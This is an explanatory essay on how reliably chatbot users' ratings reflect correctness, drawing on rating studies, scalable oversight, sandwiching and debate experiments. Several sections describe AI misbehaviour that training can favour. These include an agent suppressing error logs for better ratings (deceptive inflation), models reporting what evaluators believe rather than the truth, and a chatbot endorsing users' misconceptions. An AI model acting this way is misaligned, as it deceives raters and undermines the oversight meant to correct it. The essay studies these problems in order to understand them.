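There is some evidence that people and models find different questions hard, although it concerns whether people can answer questions, not whether they can check answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models, and difficulty for one was only weakly related to difficulty for the other. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, compared models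 with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o got 95.0% right and the players 41.6%, though the players were racing to press a buzzer and could answer before seeing the whole question. GPT-4o scored about nine points lower on questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry than on questions whose answers had their own article, while the players' score hardly changed. GPT-4o also often missed a question that 67% of players got right, answering "torch" instead of "lantern".

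If a question is hard for the asker to check but easy for the chatbot to answer, a thumbs-up given without checking usually goes to a right answer. Ratings are less reliable when the questions that askers can't check are also the ones the chatbot finds hard. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 500 are on topics where 90% of askers can check the answer, and 500 are on topics where 10% can. The chatbot gets 250 questions wrong in every row of this table, and only the split of those errors between the two groups changes.

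| Where the 250 wrong answers are | Share of wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 225 where most can check, 25 where few can | 23% | 69% |
| 125 in each | 45% | 75% |
| 25 where most can check, 225 where few can | 67% | 81% |

Overall approval rises by about 13 points from the top row to the bottom one, although accuracy stays the same. The chatbot in the bottom row gets the highest approval because it makes its mistakes where people can't see them.

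Ratings may also push a chatbot toward the bottom row. Correcting ten wrong answers earns about seven extra thumbs-up where most people can check, but fewer than one where few can. A developer who followed only the ratings would work on the errors most people can check, so the remaining errors would increasingly be ones few people can check. Developers also use other evidence, so this is a tendency to watch for, not a forecast.

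Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a case where feedback is biased only on a hard subset of questions, and argues that a developer who knew which questions these were could overcome the problem by concentrating on them. Knowing this would help, but in the toy model, collecting more ratings on those questions isn't enough. The developer would have to send them to people who can check the answers.

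### What would change the numbers

The toy model leaves out a lot, and some of its assumptions matter more than others. These examples all start from the topic where 10% of raters can check the answer and the gap is 8 points.

- It divides people into those who can check and those who can't, but many have a useful hunch. If the blind group approved 80% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, the gap would be 12.5 points.
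- It assumes that wrong answers are no more welcome than right ones. The man on warfarin wanted to hear that he could take ibuprofen. If blind raters approved 90% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, wrong answers would get slightly more approval overall, and a thumbs-up would be weak evidence that the answer was wrong.
- It has everyone leave a rating. If people who can check were three times as likely to rate as the others, they would supply a quarter of the ratings, and the gap would be 20 points. If they were half as likely, it would be about 4.
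- It counts only people who do check. If half of those who could check don't bother, the gap is halved.
- The sample sizes assume that the ratings are independent. If a few enthusiastic users supply many of them, the developer needs more.

So the 8-point figure shouldn't be taken literally, and the true figure may be considerably better in some topics. But under most of these changes, it still holds that when the gap is small, other factors can easily outweigh it in the ratings.

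### Feedback from people who see only part of the picture

The toy model treats the chatbot's behavior as fixed, but training on ratings changes that behavior. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They assume she forms a belief about the rest and bases her rating on it. Training then favors the behavior that looks best to her, which may not be the best behavior.

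In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and a person judges its work from a log. The second installation may fail and produce an error message, which the agent can suppress. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks it likely enough that the agent never tried, hiding errors gets the best ratings, and the agent learns to do it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when she is too suspicious. The agent then produces a long log that she would rather not read, because a short one makes her think it skipped the work. They prove that when what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, if the behavior that looks best to her isn't the best, it must involve at least one of these two problems.

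Lang and colleagues show that RLHF sometimes works better when it takes the evaluator's limited view into account. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while a version given what the evaluator could see and believed found it in three, one of them by luck. But they also prove that, in some situations, even unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs are not enough to determine her real preferences. For example, if a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no one can tell from her ratings how much she would mind the suppression. The researchers advise caution in using RLHF where evaluators can't see everything. They model an idealized evaluator who weighs every possible course of events, and they concede that real people don't do this.

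The man on warfarin, however, saw the whole answer but lacked the knowledge to judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case, with the example of someone who can read every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. They propose interpreting a rating in light of what the rater believed. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the mistake could conclude that the raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and reward that instead. By the same logic, a developer could learn from the man's thumbs-up that he wants a painkiller that is safe for him, but would still have to find out from someone else whether ibuprofen is.

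A more direct remedy is to train only on questions that the raters can judge correctly, and hope that the chatbot will be equally honest about the rest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this is not guaranteed to work. Suppose engineers label pieces of code as correct or incorrect and never make a mistake. A model could learn to report whether code is correct, or it could learn to report what an engineer would say. The two rules give identical answers throughout training, and differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find. A training method that depends only on the model's behavior, and does not otherwise favor one rule, may produce either. If the engineers do make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, a model that is good enough at earning reward will always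 say what the engineers would believe. This second result assumes a model that finds the highest-scoring answer in every situation, which no real chatbot does. The first shows only that training on perfect ratings can go wrong, not how often it will.

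## How do non-experts' ratings of answers differ from experts'?

The 8-point gap in the toy model was made up. To measure the real one, researchers need experts and non-experts to rate the same answers. If experts approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, their J is 0.70. If non-experts approve 85% and 65%, theirs is 0.20. The difference, 0.50 in this example, is the expert–novice gap. Few studies measure it this directly. Some ask the two groups different questions, and others have no independent record of which answers were right, so their results need some interpretation.

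### Patients' questions, rated by doctors and laypeople

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice, to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, the best at conveying how urgent the problem was, and the least likely to do harm. The laypeople rated all three models favorably and about equally.

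However, the two groups rated different things. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople rated how easy an answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed. They may have been right if they found three answers equally clear, and only their trust ratings have much to do with correctness. The ten laypeople were also a tiny sample of the public, with an average age of about 25 and half still studying for a first degree.

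Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians and laypeople as generally aligned. Both groups thought well of most answers, but the physicians drew sharper distinctions about which were best. The groups could still broadly agree because there were few glaring errors for the laypeople to miss. Only one of the physicians' 450 ratings flagged an invented fact.

Among Gemini's answers, laypeople put more trust in the ones the physicians rated more accurate. Among ChatGPT's, they had more trouble understanding the ones the physicians rated more accurate and complete. If people press thumbs-up partly because an answer is easy to read, their ratings would have penalized some of the ChatGPT answers that the physicians thought best.

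### Advice for people whose partners spy on them

Unlike the laypeople in that study, the raters in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) had a particular connection to the questions. In this kind of abuse, someone uses phones, shared accounts, cameras or trackers to watch or harass a partner. The researchers collected questions from online forums and from earlier research with survivors, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two of the researchers checked the answers against authoritative sources, usually two to four per question, and found 86% of the 268 answers lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety.

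Next, 114 people who had experienced such abuse each rated five answers on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings of the 22 answers that the experts considered perfect did not differ significantly from their ratings of the rest.

That result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only about 70 ratings, three or four for each of 22 answers. By a rough calculation, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.3 points on the scale of 0 to 3, and the average confidence ratings of the best-liked and least-liked chatbots were only 0.37 points apart. The survivors also weren't asked whether the advice was correct. Someone can feel quite confident about changing all her passwords even if this won't stop an ex from posting about her online.

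Of the four chatbots, Aimee gave the answers that survivors were most confident about, on average, but the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four. GPT-4o had the lowest share, 54%, although the experts reviewed many more of its answers, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable. The survivors' ratings of Aimee, Claude and GPT-4o were also too close to rank reliably. The survivors rated Ruth lower than the other three, and the experts found it the least accurate. But the survivors may have rated Ruth lower because its answers were long, rather than because they were inaccurate. One answer ran to 692 words, and Ruth drew 41 of the 71 comments complaining of overwhelming advice.

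Many of the faults the experts found were omissions. In 49 cases, an answer failed to mention that spyware can survive a factory reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in protections. In 80 cases, it failed to warn that changing a device or account could provoke the abuser. Readers are unlikely to notice that a warning is missing unless they already know about the risk. Many survivors did know about the second risk, and the fear that an abuser would retaliate came up 72 times in their written comments. A developer who read those comments would have learned something that the scores didn't show.

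### Three doctors, three error counts

Both comparisons treat the experts as the standard, but experts disagree with each other. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about drug treatment that hospital staff, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to an advice center in Hannover in 2023. Three doctors compared the center's answers with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model.

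| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged for an error | Center's answers flagged for an error | Preferred the center's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year's experience | 32 (45.7%) | 4 (5.7%) | 69 of 70 |
| Resident, 4 years' experience | 23 (32.9%) | 5 (7.1%) | 68 of 70 |
| Clinical pharmacologist, 23 years' experience | 39 (55.7%) | 12 (17.1%) | 70 of 70 |

The doctors agreed almost completely about which answer was better (0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less about which answers contained errors (0.49). Voters comparing two answers side by side can therefore pick the better one even when they can't agree on what is wrong with the other, at least when one is much worse. However, the doctors recognized the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 attempts, so they may have been voting partly against the chatbot.

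The error counts don't follow seniority. The resident with one year's experience flagged nine more chatbot answers than the resident with four. Nobody had independently established which answers were wrong, so the junior doctor may have been more perceptive or just quicker to object. A study that used the four-year resident as its expert would have reported many fewer errors than one that used the pharmacologist. The resident is an expert compared with the man on warfarin, but he might miss things that a specialist in drug interactions would catch.

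### What people go by when they can't check

Raters who don't know whether an answer is right must be basing their ratings on something else. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a possible example. Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a study, and it replied that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He knew this was wrong because he had co-written the study, which had not looked at memory at all. The summary was well written and confident, and he thinks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. A reader who didn't know the study could have judged the summary only by those features.

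The time a chatbot takes to reply can affect how people rate its answers. *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”* (Elgan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 adults used a chatbot that answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The researchers set the delay independently of the question and answer, so it was unrelated to accuracy. Participants generally preferred the slower answers, though the wait frustrated some of them, and NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better* reports that they rated answers most useful when the delay was nine seconds. If this holds outside the laboratory, making a chatbot faster without changing anything else might lower its ratings.

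The evidence on how an answer's wording and length affect ratings is older and clearer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used models that are now old. They showed 301 people answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects or trivia questions.

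The researchers measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgment 1. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey to readers.

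This score can be compared with the toy model because, for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it equals (1 + J) / 2. A score of 0.59 therefore corresponds to a J of about 0.18, which is closer to the topic where 10% of raters can check the answer (J = 0.08) than to the one where 90% can (J = 0.72). The comparison is rough because these people gave probabilities, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers also chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Everyday questions would include more that are easy to judge.

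Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. In one version of the experiment, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all versions, people who read long explanations scored 0.54, the same as the toy model gives when 10% of raters can check. People who read only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" scored 0.57. The difference is too small to show that explanations made people worse judges, but there is no sign that they helped.

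People were, however, much less confident in an answer that began by saying the model wasn't sure. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose expressions of doubt matched its internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judging an answer by its wording therefore works if the wording depends on how likely the answer is to be right, but in the ordinary explanations it mostly didn't.

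The participants usually accepted what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answer, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Deferring for lack of an independent view was reasonable, because when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. But the model was right on about half of the questions overall, so it did worse than usual where people overruled it. They sometimes sensed that an answer was doubtful even though they couldn't supply a better one. A thumbs-down from such a person would therefore have carried a little information.

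Researchers at Penn State found that users were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

### Being told that you are right

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with what they already think. This is harder to correct for than length or tone, because the same answer will please one person and annoy another.

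In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two training programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on each program with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program. One endorsed any misconceptions they expressed, and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two chatbots to behave alike when a student had no misconceptions.

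With the corrective chatbot, the students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all four errors would have brought. With the agreeable one, they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings, but probably not one as large as the difference in their results.

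Two of the students show how this happened. One asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several rounds trying to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterward. The other was sure the program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The corrective chatbot correctly said that it was; overfitting was one of the planted errors. The student ignored the advice and then rated the chatbot low on reliability because it had insisted on the point. In a developer's records, that rating would count against a correct answer.

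The students did give the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and they thought the program they had repaired with it had improved more. They could see the improvement because running the program displayed its scores. Yet in the same sitting, they rated the chatbots as equally helpful. A developer might have learned more by asking the students how the repair went than by asking them about the chatbot.

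### When accuracy does move ratings

People seem to have more than these cues to go on, since they trusted accurate answers much more than inaccurate ones in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The study's 115 participants, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, saw 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Ten of the chatbot's replies were accurate and five were not. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' trust by about two points on a seven-point scale.

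In the pooled figures, people called an accurate reply accurate 75% of the time and an inaccurate one accurate 23% of the time, which gives a J of about 0.53. In the toy model, about two-thirds of raters would have to be able to check the reply to produce a gap that large. As far as the survey recorded, these people had no medical training, yet they did far better than the 8-point example would suggest.

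Tone didn't matter much either. People thought the chatbot sounded confident whether the reply was phrased firmly or tentatively. This seems to conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found, but saying "I am not sure" is a much plainer signal than a tentative tone. Most adults also know something about heartburn, whereas few know much about the academic subjects in the earlier experiments. Perhaps people rely on tone mainly when they have no better way to judge an answer, though neither study tested that.

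There are reasons to think that 0.53 is too high for an ordinary user reading a single reply:

- An AI system wrote the replies, including the wrong ones, on request. Errors made to order may be more obvious than the ones chatbots make by accident.
- Each health problem had three replies, and going by the paper's numbering, the wrong one was always the second. The researchers did not shuffle them, and people could go back and change their answers. So they could notice that one reply disagreed with the other two.
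- The authors decided which replies were accurate, without a clinician's review.

In the same study, people who felt more confident about understanding health information trusted the replies no more or less than others did. This doesn't show whether knowledge helps people judge answers, because knowledgeable people could trust right answers more and wrong ones less, leaving their average trust unchanged. The study also relied on participants' own assessments of their knowledge.

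### Does the gap widen with difficulty?

The argument that ratings say least about the hardest questions requires that non-experts' J falls as questions get harder for them. It does not require the expert–novice gap to keep growing. These made-up figures show why:

| | Experts' J | Non-experts' J | Expert–novice gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hard for non-experts only | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
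| Hard for experts too | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When experts and non-experts rate answers similarly, it may be because both groups can judge them or because neither can. If neither can, replacing users with expert reviewers would help very little. A study that reports only how closely the two groups agree doesn't show which is the case.

The figures from Denecke and Gabarron can be broken down by health problem, which gives a rough idea of whether familiarity matters.

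| Health problem | Right replies called accurate | Wrong reply called accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 63 points |
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 56 points |
| Rash | 76% | 22% | 54 points |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% | 51 points |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 75% | 36% | 39 points |

People did best on heartburn, probably the most familiar of the five problems, and worst on the headache with visual disturbance, probably the least familiar. Only 42% said the wrong reply about the headache was inaccurate, and the rest accepted it or weren't sure. This order is what we would expect if people judge answers better on subjects they know. But each problem had only one wrong reply, so a single obvious error could explain the difference, and nobody measured how hard each reply was to judge.

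Comparing experiments gives the same impression. J was about 0.53 for everyday health problems and about 0.18 for the questions used by Steyvers and colleagues. But these experiments differed in nearly everything else, including the models, the participants and how the researchers chose the questions. Within the older work, people did no better with trivia than with professional and academic questions, although one would expect them to know more of the trivia. That counts a little against the argument, but the trivia questions weren't easy, since the researchers had again picked many on which the model was unsure.

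The three doctors in Hannover may offer the best hint of how expertise affects ratings. The pharmacologist had more experience than the two residents, and it seems to have made more difference where the errors were subtle. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were blatant, such as calling Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. The center's worst mistakes were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin increases the risk of bleeding. The pharmacologist flagged 1.2 times as many of ChatGPT's answers as one resident and 1.7 times as many as the other. For the center's answers, the ratios were 3 and 2.4. The counts are small, and some of the extra flags could have been false alarms.

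If that pattern is real, it matters for newer chatbots, whose mistakes are less often obvious. The physicians who rated ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found hardly any invented facts, but they still saw clear differences in how complete the answers were and how they handled urgency. Laypeople are least likely to notice these kinds of differences. As models improve, a smaller share of their answers may be wrong, but users may approve a larger share of those wrong answers.

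People also seem to lose more trust after an error on a task that looks easy than after one on a task that looks hard, according to earlier findings cited by Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*. A chatbot that gets a simple sum wrong may therefore lose more approval than one that gets a drug interaction wrong, even among people who learn of both mistakes.

None of this evidence comes from a study that set the difficulty of the questions in advance and measured how non-experts' ratings changed as it rose. Experiments in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model come closer, because they use questions the non-experts can't answer alone. Based on the studies described so far, people who know less about a subject are probably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it is unknown how quickly their judgment worsens as their knowledge decreases.

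### Askers' ratings of their own answers

None of these studies compared askers' own ratings with expert verdicts on the same answers. The laypeople and the abuse survivors rated answers to other people's questions, and the people who read about heartburn were imagining that they had it. The machine-learning students asked their own questions, but about an exercise the researchers had set, and they rated each chatbot as a whole. Sharma and colleagues had thumbs ratings from real Claude users, but used a classifier instead of experts.

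People who ask a chatbot a real question have more at stake than these raters, but they are also less likely to know the subject, since people who know it have less reason to ask. A survey about heartburn includes many people who know what to do about it and would never ask a chatbot, so it probably overstates how well askers can judge the answers.

A developer with enough user ratings on file could measure how those ratings differ from experts' judgments by taking a random sample of rated answers, hiding the ratings, and asking experts whether each answer was right. Suppose a tenth of the rated answers are wrong, and users approve 81% of the right ones and 73% of the wrong ones, as in the toy model's harder topic. Experts reviewing 5,000 answers would find about 500 wrong ones, enough to measure the 8-point gap in approval to within about 4 points either way. At ten minutes per answer, the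 review would take more than 800 hours of expert time for one subject.

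## What have experiments with non-expert judges and a stronger model shown?

In the experiments described so far, people mostly read an answer and then judged it. Someone who doubts a chatbot can also question it, ask it to argue the other side, or look things up elsewhere. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight study whether such help lets people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models gain important knowledge or abilities that their supervisors lack.

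### How sandwiching works

This is awkward to test. If nobody can tell whether a model's answers are right, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked either. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around the problem, called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model already does better than most people but worse than experts. It has three roles:

- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the knowledge they would need to do it or to check the model's work.
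- The model has most of that knowledge, but doesn't reliably use it to give good answers.
- The experts can judge the work reliably, and they stay out of the way until the end.

An experiment then runs as follows.

1. Researchers choose a task and keep the experts' help, including anything they have written on the subject, away from the non-experts.
2. The non-experts use some method, such as cross-examining the model, to get good answers out of it. They stop when they are convinced that the method works.
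3. The experts check the results and compare them with what they could have achieved themselves.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

The aim is a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed on their first attempt, without step 3. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The man on warfarin is in a similar position, except that no expert checks his result. Sandwiching also requires experts who still outperform the model, and not every field has them.

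### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

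| Share of questions answered correctly | Exams | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that its own reward model scored highest. People chatting with the model scored about ten points higher than that on both tasks.

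The researchers hired ten people, five for each task, and then excluded the best performer in each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, and the experiment needed participants who did worse than the model on their own. But excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help, and the results for each task come from only four people.

The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone with a real question can't do this. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it meant they didn't have to decide for themselves whether their method was good enough to trust.

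Participants were also too confident. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. The method of combining votes probably contributed, because it multiplies the participants' probabilities together as if each person had independent evidence, even though they had all consulted the same model. Under this method, four people who are each 80% sure of the same answer come out more than 99% sure.

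### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

On the exam questions, people and a model that each scored 57% alone reached 75% together. Participants thought it had helped to ask for facts and definitions before asking the whole question, to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to reset the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise taken the model's word. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examination exposed errors. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages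 were 3.6 and 5.8.

The message counts can't settle this, because a hard question tends to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer, even if the conversation helps. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. There were four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and someone who scores 57% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. Suppose she answers that 43% herself, and on the other 57% accepts the word of a model that is right 57% of the time. Her score is then

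0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This is what the participants actually scored. The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answers to, and that the model does as well on the other questions as on those.

For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. People may have done some real checking here, since they could ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the length of the conversation.

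Someone who asks a question because he doesn't know the answer can use only the deferring half of this strategy. If the 43% in the calculation becomes zero, his score is 57%, the same as the model's. Deferring may well be the best he can do, and with a good chatbot it will usually get him the right answer. But ratings that defer to the model don't help a developer find its mistakes.

This also limits what anyone can conclude from studies in which people and a model do well as a team. The nurse who looks up what she doesn't know will get more questions right over the year than she or the chatbot would alone. But much of that success comes from questions she could already answer, so she never asked the chatbot about them or rated its answers.

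### Questions that almost nobody could answer

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they knew little about. They gave 192 people one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed between two possible answers, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recommended the questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment, warned participants that the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and told them not to look anything up.

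When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants scored 55% on their first guesses and 71% after talking to the model, a large improvement but still slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model's direct answers.

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. People who were better at the task than the AI did better still with its help, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

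However, participants did much worse than 71% when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and participants chose the right answer on 72 of them, or 37.5%. To score 71% overall, they must have chosen the right answer about 82% of the time when the model was right. If agreeing with the model counts as an approving rating, they approved about 82% of right answers and at most 62.5% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.20. This is close to the 0.18 from the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

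These participants were worse at answering than someone who always agreed with the model, but better at rating its answers. For every 100 answers, they rejected about 13 of the 75 right ones and 9 of the 25 wrong ones, so their accuracy was four points below the model's. But about 41% of the answers they rejected were wrong, compared with 25% of all answers, so a developer could have learned a little from their rejections.

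Even these figures may overstate participants' ability to judge the answers. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant had overcome a wrong answer from the model. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. The other 12 included slips, the use of an outside source, and conversations that yielded nothing useful. Skillful questioning worked in about a fifth of all cases where the model was wrong. The researchers also warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that lies competently.

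Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They shifted less toward the model's preferred answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The accuracy result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Overall, they were 73% accurate and the others were 69% accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

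### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The participants in that experiment had no outside sources and spent only about seven minutes on each question. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that most but not all of GPT-4's answers were right. Half also got a list from GPT-4 of things worth checking.

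The model was again right 75% of the time. Freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group improved on the model. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful, which may explain why it didn't help.

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer when it was right but also, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group of freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

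Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what a person already believes. Participants may have become surer of the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The man on warfarin could easily do the same, because each statement in the reply about ibuprofen would check out, and each successful check could make him surer of a dangerous answer.

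Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer first may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the model's own. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if true, it would be a reason to have reviewers form their own view before they see the chatbot's answer.

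### Hearing from both sides

Showing people arguments for both answers is a simple form of debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Debate works only if telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

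In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with people in all the roles, including members of New York University's debate team. The judges chose between two answers to a difficult question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. The debaters had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single expert, or consultant, who argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, so about half of the consultants defended the wrong one.

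Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. Debates were also about a third shorter. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultations where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent had a strong incentive to bring up that evidence.

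Judges also got some debates wrong. In a quarter of these, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultation. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultations. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, so in consultations judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues expected this to change as models became more persuasive.

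*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI systems as the experts and included 21 human judges. Accuracy varied much more between judges after consultations than after debates, almost entirely because of consultations in which the AI defended the wrong answer. When it defended the right answer, accuracy varied about as much as it did after debates. Letting judges ask questions, rather than only read the arguments, made no significant difference. According to Recchia and colleagues, the same research found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

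### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The consultant in these experiments defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. No developer would release a chatbot that unreliable, and someone who always trusts a chatbot that is right 95% of the time scores 95%. Debate can therefore make judges more accurate than consultancy does without making them more accurate than they would be if they simply trusted a good model.

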